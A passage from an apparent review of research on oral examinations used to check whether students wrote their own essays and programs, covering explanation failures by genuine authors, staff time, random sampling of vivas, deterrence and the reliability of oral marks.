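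The argument is weaker when a course is meant to teach students to produce the work. Someone who studies a finished essay does not practise finding sources, deciding what to leave out, or repairing an argument that fails. Balepur and colleagues tested a related ability by asking students to add features to their web page without the coding agent. Students who had used the agent did about as well as the others, but they started from better code, and they did worse once the researchers accounted for the quality of the first version. The students had not prepared for the extra task, so the result does not show how they would have done if they had rehearsed, but it does show that having good work is different from being able to develop it.

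Quesnel and Stoesz accept that students get some benefit from studying outsourced text. But they still think it is a problem if those students score as well as students who wrote their own, because the score is then weak evidence of who wrote the text. This matters little at Cornell, where only the defence earns marks. If the essay earns most of the marks, though, the student gets credit for somebody else's writing.

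### Questions about how the work was done

To tell whether a student wrote a submission or only studied it, teachers could ask about things the submission doesn't show, such as which argument the student considered and rejected, which section came first, or what changed between the outline and the final version. A student can memorise an essay on rent control without learning that its author originally meant to argue the other side.

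None of the experiments above compared these questions with questions about content, and nobody seems to have tested whether they catch a well-prepared student. To find out, researchers would have to give some people finished work and have others produce their own, let everyone prepare, and use examiners who did not know which people had produced their work. They would also have to score each kind of question separately, because an overall mark could hide that only one kind was useful.

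A student who outsourced the work could also make up an argument they claim to have considered and rejected, and the examiner could not check this without drafts. If an AI system wrote the essay, the student could ask it for plausible alternatives the night before the examination.

Genuine authors can get these questions wrong too, especially if they used AI. Zindulka and colleagues asked participants whether each idea had been their own or had come with the chatbot's help. The estimated chance of a correct answer was 92% when participants had done everything themselves, and 64% when the idea was theirs but the chatbot had helped with the sentence. It fell to 38%, worse than guessing, when the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, so people were mostly claiming the chatbot's ideas as their own. Participants also overestimated how well they had done. A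 student who used AI for ideas with the teacher's permission could therefore sincerely and confidently give an examiner a wrong account of where those ideas came from.

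## How often do genuine authors fail to explain their own work?

If an examiner treats a poor explanation as a sign of outsourcing, every genuine author who explains their work badly becomes a false positive. In the hypothetical class of 200, where 20 students had outsourced their work, raising the detection rate by ten percentage points would catch two more of them, but the same increase in the false-positive rate would put 18 more innocent students under suspicion.

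Genuine authors can do badly even on questions about work they have just finished. In Bergh and Vassar's study, students who had written programs without AI earned only about half the marks on questions about them minutes later.

### Students with working programs

Computing teachers have long suspected that some students hand in working programs they do not understand. Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021) proposed in *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* that a computer should ask students questions about each program they submit, such as which of their functions calls itself or how many times a particular loop runs.

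Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, tried hand-written questions of this kind on an open online course in Finland in autumn 2020. The course taught web programming, in English, to working adults ranging from complete beginners to people with years of experience in the software industry. After submitting a program for automatic testing, students typed one-line answers to two or three questions about it. They received the same few points whatever they wrote.

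| Exercise | Students who answered | Wrong or irrelevant answers to each question | Students who failed at least one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join a musical note and its pitch | 82 | 5%, 33%, 28% | About a third |
| Print countdowns for three rockets | 68 | 20%, 25% | Just under a third |
| Build a piano that records what the user plays | 33 | 42%, 21%, 9% | About half |

Some of these students had submitted programs that did not work, but excluding them changes the results little. Among students whose programs passed every test, 27 of 72 (38%) gave at least one wrong answer in the first exercise, and 20 of 66 (30%) did in the second. The piano exercise is weaker evidence because many students had dropped out or skipped it by then.

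The rocket program had to announce each rocket, count down from five to zero, and print "Lift off!". Students had to nest two loops, with the outer loop running once per rocket and the inner loop counting down. One question was "Describe the responsibilities of your inner loop in few words." A common mistake was to say that the inner loop printed "Lift off!", which is printed after that loop has finished. A student who believes that has misunderstood how the program runs, even though the program is correct.

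Other answers are harder to judge. Some students wrote things like "Outer loop executes first", which is true but does not answer the question. An examiner in a viva would ask again. Lehtinen and colleagues could not always tell whether a student had misunderstood the program or had expressed the answer badly, since many were not native English speakers. But these students answered online, with nobody watching and presumably with their code to hand, which is easier in some ways than facing an examiner.

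Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023) followed up with *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, a study of 291 engineering students on a second programming course at Aalto University in spring 2021. The students each wrote a program to calculate average rainfall, and software generated two or three multiple-choice questions from each student's code. Although the researchers kept the questions simple, 79 students (27%) got at least one wrong.

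Many of those mistakes are weak evidence of whether the student understood the program. Forty-two students failed to correctly identify the variable names in their code, often because they overlooked a loop counter or a list, but they did as well in the course as everyone else. Another 36 misidentified the line that could trigger the program's error handling, and 24 of them chose the line directly above the correct one. This group did worse in the course, as did the ten students who could not identify the purpose of a line.

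The failure rate depends heavily on what the examiner asks. In another study that Lehtinen and colleagues describe, the share of correct answers ranged from 97% on questions about what was written in the code to 33% on questions that required students to trace what it did.

### How many of these students had copied?

Both Finnish courses took place before AI coding tools were in common use, but students could still have copied from classmates or internet forums. The researchers did not check who had written each program or interview students about their wrong answers.

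Copying would have to be very common to explain most of the failures. Even if 10% of the 291 engineering students had copied their programs and all of them had failed a question, 50 of the other 262 students (19%) would still have failed questions about programs they had written. Some students who copied would probably have answered correctly, because the rainfall program was short and Lehtinen and colleagues expected anyone who had mastered the first course to understand it.

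The students' later results do not show whether those who answered incorrectly had written their own programs. In the adult course, students who answered all the questions about the first exercise correctly earned a median of 98% of the points in the next four chapters, compared with 50% for students whose program worked but who got at least one question wrong. A weak grasp of programming would explain that gap, but students who had copied would probably have struggled later too.

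### The Auth+ pilot in Manitoba

In May and June 2022, a computer science instructor at the University of Manitoba required his 51 third-year students to take Auth+ quizzes on three written assignments. The first two, a thesis statement and an outline, were for practice. The third was an eight-page term paper. Quesnel and Stoesz analysed the results of the 24 students who agreed to take part in their study.

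After uploading the paper, each student had about three minutes to answer six questions about its sentences and exact wording. The pass mark was 75%, so a student needed five correct answers. Of the 23 students with a score, nine (39%) failed, six of them by one answer. With so few students, the failure rate in a larger class could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

Students with a better memory for prose tended to do better on the quiz. Quesnel and Stoesz measured this memory separately by giving students a minute to read a passage about a bank robbery and then asking about details, such as how many men burst into the bank. A test of authorship should not depend on this ability, since a person can write an essay and still remember its details poorly.

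The instructor and graders also rated each student's work for 28 possible signs of contract cheating, such as irrelevant citations and irregular document properties. Quiz scores had no clear relationship with these ratings. However, most of the signs have not been validated, and they may partly measure poor writing, since papers with more of them also got lower grades. The nine students who failed may therefore still have cheated.

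Most of the students who failed were probably genuine authors, although the 39% failure rate is not a false-positive rate, because nobody knew for certain who had written which paper. If contract cheating was as common in this group as Curtis's team estimated for Australian students, about two of the 23 had outsourced their papers, and at least seven of the nine who failed had written their own. The number of cheats may have been even lower, because the students had volunteered for a study they knew was about cheating.

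A later pilot at an Australian university also reported "high failure rates" on Auth+ quizzes. The abstract of *Supporting Responsible AI Use Through Authorship Quizzing and Assistive Video AI* (2026), co-written by staff from the company that makes Auth+, urges caution in interpreting the scores but does not give the rates.

### Researchers questioned about their own papers

The best evidence about people known to have done the work comes from researchers rather than students. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 researchers, mostly doctoral students, each on one paper they had contributed substantially to and one unfamiliar paper. They received the unfamiliar paper a day in advance but did not know exactly what the test was for. For each paper, they had 15 minutes to type answers to eight questions written by an AI system, which also marked the answers.

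The 31 authors averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen score on an author's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. Even so, Payan and colleagues put the lowest workable false-positive rate at around 20%, which would mean wrongly flagging about six of the 31. They calculated this from the same scores they were trying to classify, so the rate might well be higher with new people.

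Three participants, all junior researchers, did worse on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one. Payan and colleagues thought the lower scores probably reflected a real lack of understanding, but the interviews also suggest other explanations. One participant had been too rushed to elaborate on familiar material and had made a typing error that lowered their score. Another had spent half the time on the first question, but also admitted to gaps in their knowledge. The third lost marks for an explanation of something they had devised, and protested, "I made this up myself, I made this myself!"

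### What makes genuine authors fail?

#### Trivial or badly worded questions

Students in Manitoba complained that they could not remember exact words and that some questions used quotations or references, which were not their own writing. Quesnel and Stoesz suggest asking instead about the essay's overall meaning, such as its thesis and evidence.

If a quiz must test wording, it matters considerably which words are removed. Foltýnek, Kancko and Rychlý (2025), in *Authorship Verification Using Cloze Test with Large Language Models*, had 23 people fill in missing words in their own documents and in other people's. They removed nouns that fitted the context but were not the most obvious guess. Authors filled 84% of the gaps correctly and non-authors 27%. In an earlier study with less selective gaps, authors filled 61% correctly and non-authors 23%. The participants were friends, colleagues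 and fellow students of the researchers. The researchers did not account for how long ago each document had been written, so students might do worse on an essay from earlier in the term.

A question about meaning can still be confusing. In the interviews, 21 of the 31 researchers raised problems with unclear wording, and 23 were unsure how much detail to give. One did not know whether to answer as if to a first-year student or a professor. Payan and colleagues recommend asking about one thing at a time, stating the expected level of detail, and crediting correct answers the marker did not anticipate. In a live viva, the examiner can rephrase a question or ask for more detail, which should make some of these failures easier to avoid.

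Staff can remove other bad questions beforehand. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an automated examination at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Staff reviewed the proposed topics and removed any that were unfair at that point in the semester, that the assignment had not required, or that students could not cover in about five minutes. The automated examiner was also instructed not to penalise trivial slips.

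#### Time since writing

Memory of the work fades quickly, even over the two days between Bergh and Vassar's tests. Universities can reduce this problem by holding the viva soon after submission and letting students look at their work while they answer. At Bar-Ilan, students saw their code on one side of the screen and the questions on the other.

Access to the work also helps students who outsourced it, so examiners have to ask questions whose answers are not in the text. Payan and colleagues found that their multiple-choice questions barely separated authors from non-authors, because participants could search the paper for the answers. The test worked better without those questions. Participants thought the open questions were more revealing, especially those about why the researchers had made a choice or when a method would fail.

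#### Group work and permitted help

A genuine author may not have done every part of the work. Three of the researchers were asked questions that they could not answer but a co-author could have. One had developed the theory while a colleague decided how to implement it. Students who work on a group project, or who received permitted help from a tutor or an AI system, are in the same position.

Payan and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand exactly what they contributed, and letting them answer a limited number of questions with "I didn't work on this part". Without a limit, someone who had done none of the work could use that answer to avoid every difficult question. For individual assignments, an examiner could first ask what help the student had, then concentrate on the parts the student claims to have done alone.

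#### Fragile understanding

Some genuine authors fail to explain their work because they do not understand it. Lehtinen and colleagues point out that students can reach a working program by adapting a template they barely understand, by changing the code until the tests pass, or by following a teaching assistant's hints. The engineering students at Aalto could get such hints, and could submit the rainfall program up to ten times, with automatic feedback on each attempt.

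Experienced researchers also sometimes fail to explain their own work. One researcher told Payan and colleagues that people in their field used certain statistics because they knew they had to, without really understanding why. Another had at first relied on a mentor for the statistics in their paper, and scored zero on the questions about background knowledge.

Clearer questions and access to the work would not have removed these gaps, but a low mark for understanding need not lead to an accusation. The examination at Bar-Ilan scored understanding and authorship separately, so that a nervous student who had done the work would not be taken for one who hadn't.

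## What happens when staff question whole classes or random samples?

A university can question every student in a very large course if it has enough examiners and keeps the oral examinations short. Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied an introductory computing course in which 21 staff spent a total of about 180 hours giving each of 628 students two five-minute oral examinations, according to Sarne and colleagues. The questioning alone would take about 105 hours. Preparation, marking and gaps between students presumably took up most of the rest.

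Computing teachers have written more about this than teachers in most other subjects. Kannam and colleagues studied interviews about take-home programs in 2025, and Motallebi and colleagues mapped the research on oral examinations in computing in 2026. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes two limits that recur in this literature. Examiners' hours grow with enrolment, and consistency depends on a script.

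People who recommend questioning whole classes claim that vivas find students who do not understand their work, identify outsourced work, and deter students from outsourcing. Researchers have some measurements of understanding. The evidence that vivas identify outsourced work comes mainly from one instructor's account of suspected cases, and the evidence on deterrence is mostly what staff and students believe.

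### How much staff time do vivas take?

*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) describes an online workshop for computing teachers at which scale was the most consistent objection to oral assessment. How much staff time a viva adds depends on whether it replaces other marking. *Experiences with Remote Examination Formats in Light of GPT-4* (2023) allows three hours to prepare an oral examination and 30 minutes to examine each student. A written home examination took a working day to prepare and 20 minutes per student to mark. If a working day is eight hours, the two formats take the same time for 30 students, and the oral takes longer for any larger class. A department that marks the written work and also holds vivas needs time for both.

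The University of Sydney's *What we learned from 400+ Interactive Oral Assessments in STEM* estimates that a 3,000-word report takes at least 15 minutes to mark, while a conversation takes ten. But staff ran three or four stations for four to five hours a day over seven days to hold the 400-plus vivas. With one examiner at each station, that comes to between 84 and 140 hours, or 13 to 21 minutes per student, so the vivas may have saved little or no time.

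Rooms can be as hard to find as examiners. Staff at the University of Queensland needed quiet rooms for three solid weeks mid-semester to talk to 230 students about lesson plans the students had written. The university's booking system was not designed for this, according to *Interactive orals at scale*, published by HERDSA, an Australasian society for higher education research.

Staff can save time by examining students in groups. The University of Melbourne's *From code to conversation* describes a large computing subject in which three or four students share a 20-minute video call. Each must answer at least one question about their own code and two about the group's analysis. This takes five to seven minutes of an examiner's time per student, but an examiner who asks only one question about a student's own code has little chance to follow up a weak answer.

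Courses with hundreds of students usually rely on teaching assistants. *Implementing Oral Exams at Scale Using Graduate Student Instructors* describes oral examinations in statistical programming courses of 800 students, and notes that most published examples come from small classes where each student gets 15 to 20 minutes. At that rate, one round for 800 students would take 200 to 267 hours. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* argues that most courses with about 200 or more students could not manage human-run orals without a dedicated team of trained graders.

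*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory programming course at Utah State University in which 11 teaching assistants interviewed students after every weekly assignment. The instructor gave up one of the three weekly classes for the interviews. The department has since extended the scheme from 96 students to more than 200 without adding assistants. If the assistants share the interviews equally, each now spends about four and a half hours a week on them, up from just over two.

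Brown and Jayakumar (2026) used much less time in a course at Ohio State University, described in *Use of Oral Exams in a Materials Engineering Numerical Methods and Programing*. They gave students a week to solve three problems at home, then questioned each student about one of them, chosen at random. The instructor and two assistants fitted the vivas into existing laboratory classes.

| Course | Students | Minutes per student | Hours of questioning |
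|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory computing (Ellis) | 628 | 5, twice | 105 |
| Science and engineering, Sydney | 400 | 10 | 67 |
| Lesson plans, Queensland | 230 | 10 | 38 |
| Introductory programming, Utah State | 96 | 15, every week | 24 a week |
| Materials engineering, Ohio State | 53 | 8 | 7 |

The last column multiplies students by planned minutes, but real sessions can run over. Of the 92 Utah students who answered a question about what they disliked, 13 complained that assistants went well past the 15 minutes. One described an interview that lasted an hour and 20 minutes because the assistant kept adding questions.

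### Do vivas find students who do not understand their work?

Many reports on oral examinations rely on the impressions of the people involved. In *A Multi-Institutional Assessment of Oral Exams in Software Courses*, Ohmann and Novak (2025) examined five classes of about 20 students at two small institutions. They judged the format effective, based on their own experience as instructors and on student surveys. Their examinations covered the whole course rather than submitted work. In *Oral Proficiency Exams in High Enrollment Computer Sciences Courses*, Reckinger and Reckinger (2021) examined students individually three times a term in much larger classes, and also relied on a student survey.

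Comparing each student's mark for unsupervised work with their mark for a viva on it would be more informative. If students can hand in good work without understanding it, the two marks should be only weakly related.

Sarne's team made this comparison at Bar-Ilan University, although an AI system, rather than staff, examined the students and marked both their typed answers and their code. Among 216 students, the correlation between the two marks was −0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both marks rank the students identically. The marks for the answers had a correlation of 0.42 with students' degree averages, so the examination measured something about academic ability that the code marks missed.

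This does not mean that students had outsourced the code. The course allowed AI, and writing tidy code is a different skill from explaining it. A correlation does not show how many students had good code and a poor viva, or how far apart their two marks were. The team also did not check the marks against those of human examiners.

*Midterm oral exams add value as a predictor* compares oral marks with written examination marks in several engineering courses. Scores on a low-stakes midterm oral helped to predict scores on the final written examination, even after the researchers controlled for midterm written scores. Orals can evidently measure something about learning that written examinations miss. But the students did none of the written work at home, so the study does not show what an oral adds to a coursework mark.

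Some Scandinavian programmes could supply better figures, because their examiners grade the written work first and may adjust the grade after an oral. If a university kept both grades, it could report how often they differed and by how much. Some of the differences would arise because examiners mark differently. At Ohio State, for example, the instructor initially gave much lower oral marks than the assistants, and Brown and Jayakumar raised the marks of the instructor's students to compensate. Without further evidence, such as drafts or an admission, even a large drop in a student's grade would not show that someone else had done the work.

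#### Does learning improve?

Fowles and colleagues instead compared results on the same two supervised multiple-choice examinations, which the same instructor had set in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the first two years, students could not use AI and the whole assignment mark came from the program. In 2025 they could use AI freely, but 70% of the assignment mark came from the interview. A student who could not explain the code would lose most of the marks, whether or not AI had written it.

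The 2025 class did between 0.15% worse and 2.4% better than the earlier classes, depending on the examination and the year, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Fowles and colleagues say the course enhances understanding, but the examination results don't support that claim. They do make a fall in scores of more than about three percentage points unlikely, so students probably learned about as much as before.

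The interviews may not explain this result, because the 2025 students also watched lectures at home and spent class time on exercises, which could have helped them learn. A class that could use AI freely without interviews would have been a better comparison, but Utah State did not have one.

### Do staff identify outsourced work?

Most of these courses could not establish, even in principle, who had written the submissions. Utah State and Ohio State allowed students to use AI at home, so staff had no reason to check authorship. They were looking for students who could not explain the work they had submitted.

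Ethan Dickey's competitive programming course at Purdue University forbade AI for most assignments. About 100 students a term solve short algorithmic problems every week, and an online system tests their programs. The most detailed case in *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (Dickey, 2025) began when teaching assistants noticed students using an advanced search technique that the course would not teach for another two topics. Staff read every accepted program and found 15 students who had used it.

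Staff interviewed all 15 students, decided that 11 had copied, and cleared the other four, who were strong students and had worked out the idea together on a whiteboard. Similarity software had flagged only a few of the 15. The interviews apparently helped the four who were cleared, because they would have looked guilty if judged by their programs alone.

Staff asked two or three of the 11 to open ChatGPT and show their history, which gave them evidence beyond the interview. Dickey does not describe similar checks for the rest. In the course's other cases, nearly every suspect "faltered in explanation" or confessed, but Dickey does not say how many did each. A confession is much stronger evidence than a faltering explanation, particularly since genuine authors often falter too.

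The base rate of copying was probably also high, since these students were already under suspicion, usually because their programs closely matched other people's. Dickey also cannot calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many students copied a program but either never came under suspicion or explained it well enough to pass.

Dickey calls one question in the interview protocol the course's "silver bullet": where did you struggle, or what bug did you have, and how did you fix it? In Dickey's experience, students who took a shortcut can rarely answer it, and those who can tend to be quick learners who understand the solution anyway. This is encouraging for questions about how students produced their work. But Dickey did not test the question on a group of students who had done their own work, some of whom would surely have forgotten their bugs.

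### Do vivas deter students from outsourcing?

Staff often say that oral assessment deters cheating. The University of Sydney's *‘Tell me what you learned’* calls individual oral assessment a powerful deterrent against contract cheating and misuse of AI. It describes business courses of 50 to 115 students, in which each student spends 10 to 15 minutes presenting recommendations and then answering questions. The staff noticed fewer appeals against marks after they introduced the format, but they did not measure how often students outsourced their work before or after.

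In *Sampled vivas are pivotal in combating AI cheating*, Brumby, Cox and colleagues (2025) mention a report that misconduct fell significantly at the University of South Australia after it replaced written examinations with orals in some subjects, but they give no figures. The orals replaced examinations, not coursework, so the report provides little evidence on whether vivas deter students from outsourcing essays. Recorded misconduct can also fall because staff have become worse at noticing it.

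About 90% of the Utah students agreed that the interviews motivated them to understand their code better, and 65% agreed that the interviews helped them avoid relying too much on AI. But 27 of 92 said they had used AI to write code for them.

Fowles and colleagues also recorded what students did in their code editors. Insertions of more than two characters at once, which include pasted text and accepted AI suggestions, accounted for 61% of all characters entered in 2024 and 68% in 2025. The software did not record where the text came from, so some of it may have been code students had written elsewhere. Still, AI use probably rose, as one would expect after the course lifted its ban. The number of keystrokes and the time students spent in the editor did not clearly change.

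Fowles and colleagues suspect that students kept working on their code because they had to explain it in the interview. That is plausible, although most students said they spent less than 15 minutes on extra preparation. The records are consistent with vivas encouraging students to engage with their code, whoever wrote it, but they don't show that vivas discourage students from having AI write it.

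At Purdue, Dickey introduced random interviews in spring 2025 and considers them a powerful deterrent. Confirmed plagiarism incidents rose from 18 the term before to 46 that term, but this doesn't show that the interviews failed, because the AI rules and the checking also changed. In autumn 2024 students could use AI freely for roughly the last 40% of the course, so less of their AI use broke the rules. In spring 2025 they could use it freely for only one week. Staff also read every accepted program on one topic that term, which is how they found the 15 students with the advanced technique. More thorough checking can increase the number of recorded cases even if cheating declines.

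### What can a random sample achieve?

For large classes, the University of Waterloo suggests examining only a sample of students. Brumby and colleagues propose questioning about 10% of students on their written work at short notice. They would present the viva as a chance for students to explain their ideas, and would follow up if a student knew far less than their writing suggested. They have not tested this proposal.

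A small sample can catch a student who outsources often. Suppose staff check a share *s* of submissions, chosen at random each time. If a student outsources *k* pieces, staff check none of them with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*, so the chance that they check at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. When staff check 10% of submissions and the student outsources eight, the chance is 57%.

A check does not always expose the student. If each one detects outsourced work 80% of the time, the chance of exposure is 8% for each piece, and 1 − 0.92^8, or about 49%, over eight pieces:

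| Outsourced pieces | Chance of being caught if staff check 10% | Chance of being caught if staff check 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 16% |
| 2 | 15% | 29% |
| 4 | 28% | 50% |
| 8 | 49% | 75% |

A student who buys a single essay is therefore quite safe, and that essay might be worth a large part of the grade.

The 80% is an assumption, and no course described here has measured such a rate. The calculation also treats the checks as independent, but a student who prepares well for one viva will probably prepare well for the next. In the extreme case, 80% of students who outsource work would fail every viva and the rest would pass every one. The chance of catching a randomly chosen student who outsources all eight pieces would then be 46%, only slightly lower, but the well-prepared students would never be caught.

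The number of wrongly suspected students grows in the same way. If 20 students in the hypothetical class of 200 outsource all eight of the term's assignments and the others do their own, checking 10% of the work would take about 160 ten-minute vivas. That is about 27 hours of questioning, compared with 267 hours for checking everything. Staff would catch about 10 of the 20. With a false-positive rate of 10%, they would also wrongly suspect about 14 of the 180 students who did their own work at least once.

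This is a particular problem for sampled vivas because they cannot easily count towards the grade. At Utah State everyone took the interview, so a student who explained their code badly received a lower mark. If only one student in ten faces a viva, deducting marks for a poor explanation would be hard to defend to the students who were called. The department may then have little choice but to ignore the result or start an investigation.

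#### How staff choose the sample

The formula assumes that being called once does not change a student's chance of being called again. A department might prefer to call everyone exactly once, which seems fairer. If it questioned a tenth of the class after each of ten assignments, a student who had decided in advance to outsource eight of them would have an 80% chance of being questioned about an outsourced one. But a student who did their own work until called could outsource everything afterwards with no risk of being questioned about it.

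Dickey's scheme partly avoids this. Staff called in about ten students a week, reaching every student at least once in the term and some two or three times. The selected students learned on Monday that they had to come in that week. They answered questions about one randomly chosen problem from the week before, without seeing their code.

The scheme checked about 10% of the students each week, but a much smaller share of their work. Each student needed to solve about 42 problems over the 12-week course, so 100 students handed in about 4,200 programs. About 120 interviews on one problem each would cover roughly 3% of them. By the same formula, a student who copied eight problems had about a one in five chance of being questioned about at least one of them.

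The penalty for a first offence was two points for each copied one-point problem, so a student who was caught ended up one point down. Students had a 3% chance of being questioned about a particular problem, so the interviews alone would have reduced the expected gain from copying only slightly. Students also risked detection by similarity software, had to sit a final examination if caught, and faced failure for a second offence. They may also have overestimated the risk from interviews, which would make the interviews a stronger deterrent.

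At Ohio State, everyone had a viva, but it sampled their work by covering only one of three problems. A student who had failed to understand one problem had a one in three chance of being asked about it, while a student who understood none was certain to be asked about a problem they didn't understand. Since every student was questioned, Brown and Jayakumar could include the result in the mark.

To test whether random checks change behaviour, a university could announce them in a randomly chosen half of the tutorial groups in a large course. It would need to estimate outsourcing the same way in both halves, for example with an anonymous list experiment, because counting the cases staff caught would make the half with more checks look worse.

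## How consistent are the marks given in oral examinations?

Two students who understand their essays equally well can get different marks in a viva because one had a stricter examiner, luckier questions or ten more minutes to talk. Researchers usually express the consistency of marks, or reliability, as a coefficient between 0, where marks are pure chance, and 1, where a second comparable viva would rank everyone in the same order. Examining bodies often want at least 0.8.

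Suppose 200 students take two comparable vivas, and staff list the 20 lowest scorers each time. If marks follow a bell curve and the reliability is 0.8, about 11 students will be on both lists. If the reliability is 0.4, only about five will be, compared with two expected by chance. A department that investigated its lowest scorers after one short viva might therefore investigate a largely different group if it repeated the viva a week later.

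Medical examiners have studied this problem longest. Memon, Joughin and Memon (2010), in *Oral assessment and postgraduate medical examinations*, reviewed the orals that doctors take to qualify as specialists. They raised concerns about validity, reliability and fairness, noted that some countries had moved away from the format, and called for urgent research. Universities have been adopting orals for reasons largely unrelated to consistent marking. Nallaya, Gentili and colleagues (2024), in *The validity, reliability, academic integrity and integration of oral assessments*, mention pressure from regulators, worries about graduates' job prospects, falling student engagement and rising misconduct.

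### Would another examiner give the same mark?

The simplest test of consistency is to have several examiners mark the same performance. In *Bedre Skole* (2025), a Norwegian magazine for teachers, Karianne Skovholt describes a study in which 37 teachers graded recordings of two school students' oral examinations. Their marks, on Norway's scale of 1 to 6, spread over four grades, although most fell within a spread of two. The teachers had all watched the same questions and answers, so these differences came entirely from the marking. Norway has no national criteria for these examinations, which probably made the disagreement worse.

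Medical examiners have also marked inconsistently. The American Board of Internal Medicine decided in 1972 to stop using the "long case", in which a doctor sees a patient and then answers examiners' questions. Its examiners had agreed 43% of the time, only five percentage points more than expected by chance. Bax (2014), in *Oral Exams what works and what does not*, summarises a study of 40 medical students and six consultant psychiatrists that also found poor agreement, and found that what the students said was not the main influence on their results.

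Examiners can also rank students identically and still disagree about who passes. If one examiner always gives five marks fewer than another, their marks correlate perfectly, but students whom the lenient examiner narrowly passes fail with the strict one. Bax cites a 1968 study by Holloway and colleagues in which examiners agreed closely, but not on pass/fail decisions. Brown and Jayakumar could correct for the harsh marker at Ohio State only because there were other markers to compare with, which a department with one examiner doesn't have.

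#### What happens when two examiners confer?

Norwegian schools use two examiners, usually the student's own teacher and a teacher from another school, who has the final say if they disagree. Syverud and Prøitz analysed recordings of 29 conversations in which such pairs settled a grade, and Syverud describes the results in *Bedre Skole*. The conversations lasted between 40 seconds and nine minutes, and the outside examiner proposed a grade first in 26 of them. When that examiner was undecided between two grades, the student's teacher nearly always argued for the higher one. One outside examiner invited this, telling the teacher to "fight a little for your students".

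Syverud thinks the arrangement helps to balance a teacher's loyalty against an outsider's detachment. It may well do so, but a jointly agreed grade doesn't show how closely the two examiners' independent judgements match. To measure that, each examiner would have to write down a mark before they spoke to each other.

### Would other questions give the same mark?

Two examiners who independently give the same mark have still heard only one set of answers. Suppose they ask a student about the two studies of rent control that the student knows best, and both award 75. They have good evidence about the quality of those answers, but they don't know how the student would have answered questions about the third study, which the student misread.

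Kroboth and colleagues (1992) studied an American clinical examination in which doctors took two long cases with two examiners. The examiners agreed only moderately, with a coefficient of 0.40. The overall result was a very poor guide to how the same doctor would do with other cases and examiners, with a generalisability coefficient below 0.1.

Results from the United Kingdom's membership examination for general practitioners are more encouraging. *Achieving acceptable reliability in oral examinations* (Wass, Wakeford and colleagues, 2003) analysed the marks of 896 candidates. Each took two 20-minute orals with different pairs of examiners, who had planned questions on ten topics in advance. Differences between candidates accounted for 41% of the variation in marks, the content of the orals for 32%, and examiners and general error for 27%. Reliability across topics was 0.65, still short of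 0.8 even though the examination was carefully organised and each candidate had four examiners.

*Assessing professional competence* (Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) explains that competence depends heavily on the particular problem, so someone who handles one case well may handle the next one badly. Examiners therefore need to cover a lot of material before they can draw conclusions about a candidate.

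In Danish school examinations, students discuss only one topic, drawn by lot, after preparing for between 24 minutes and an hour. Julie Marie Isager argues in *Konstrukt, generalisering og held ved mundtlige eksaminer i gymnasiet* ("Construct, generalisation and luck in oral examinations in upper secondary school") that this format assumes the result will generalise very widely.

Marks also depend on luck when examiners choose their own questions. *Inter-examiner reliability of the clinical parts of MRCPsych part II examinations*, a study of British psychiatry examinations, warns that examiners may concentrate on their pet interests. A student whose examiner loves econometrics will have a harder viva on rent control than one whose examiner prefers history.

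A viva on submitted work has an advantage over these examinations because an essay contains less material than general practice. Ten questions might cover most of what matters in a 2,000-word essay. The mark may then reflect the student's understanding of that essay fairly well, but still be a poor guide to their understanding of the course.

### Length, help and the examiner's day

Students may also get very different amounts of time. In *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating*, Brownlie describes a study of Norwegian secondary schools in which opening presentations ran from 5 to 16 minutes and the discussions afterwards from 7 to 23 minutes. In a follow-up study, some students were asked fewer than ten questions and others nearly 50 by the same examiners.

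Syverud's doctoral thesis found similar variation in examination time and the number of questions, according to the University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public Defence* (2024). Examiners also questioned some students on a narrower part of the curriculum than others. These differences appeared both between pairs of examiners and among students examined by the same pair, so giving every student the same two examiners would not have eliminated the differences.

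Asking students different numbers of questions can be fair. An examiner might ask a fluent student five broad questions and help a hesitant one along with 30 small ones. But the hesitant student has taken a different examination, and the examiner has to decide how much of each answer was the student's own. Brownlie's figures don't show how much the grades would have changed if everyone had been asked the same number of questions.

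Examiners often help students without meaning to. *Asking more than one question in one turn in oral examinations* (2021) finds that when examiners in recorded Norwegian examinations asked several questions together, the extra questions supported students' answers and gave them hints. For example, an examiner who asks, "Why did you choose Berlin? Was it the data, or did you want a city with strict rules?" gives the student two acceptable answers to choose from.

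Vonen, Solem and Skovholt (2022), in *Managing students' insufficient answers in oral examinations*, studied what teachers did after a weak answer. Some rephrased the question and supplied more information, while others moved on. A student whose question is rephrased can still earn the marks for it, but a student whose teacher moves on can only earn marks elsewhere, so two students with equally weak first answers could finish with different grades.

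A student's grade may also depend on the order of candidates and the day of the examination. In one of the conversations that Syverud quotes, the outside examiner says that the candidate, like the previous two, was "in between" grades. In another, an examiner says that the pair had agreed that day to give students the benefit of the doubt. Neither remark proves that a grade would have been different on another day, but a borderline student might have received the lower grade from a pair without that agreement. Students also have good and bad days. To measure that effect, researchers would have to examine the same people twice on comparable questions, which few departments have time to do.

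### How many vivas make a reliable mark?

Luck tends to even out if students take several vivas. Psychologists estimate how much this helps with the Spearman-Brown formula. If one viva has reliability *r*, the combined mark from *k* comparable vivas has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If one short oral has a reliability of 0.4, six comparable orals together have a reliability of (6 × 0.4) / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2.4 / 3 = 0.8. Schaffer's course at Cornell has six defences. Nobody has measured their reliability, but if it were 0.4 for each, the six together would meet the usual standard, which none would meet alone.

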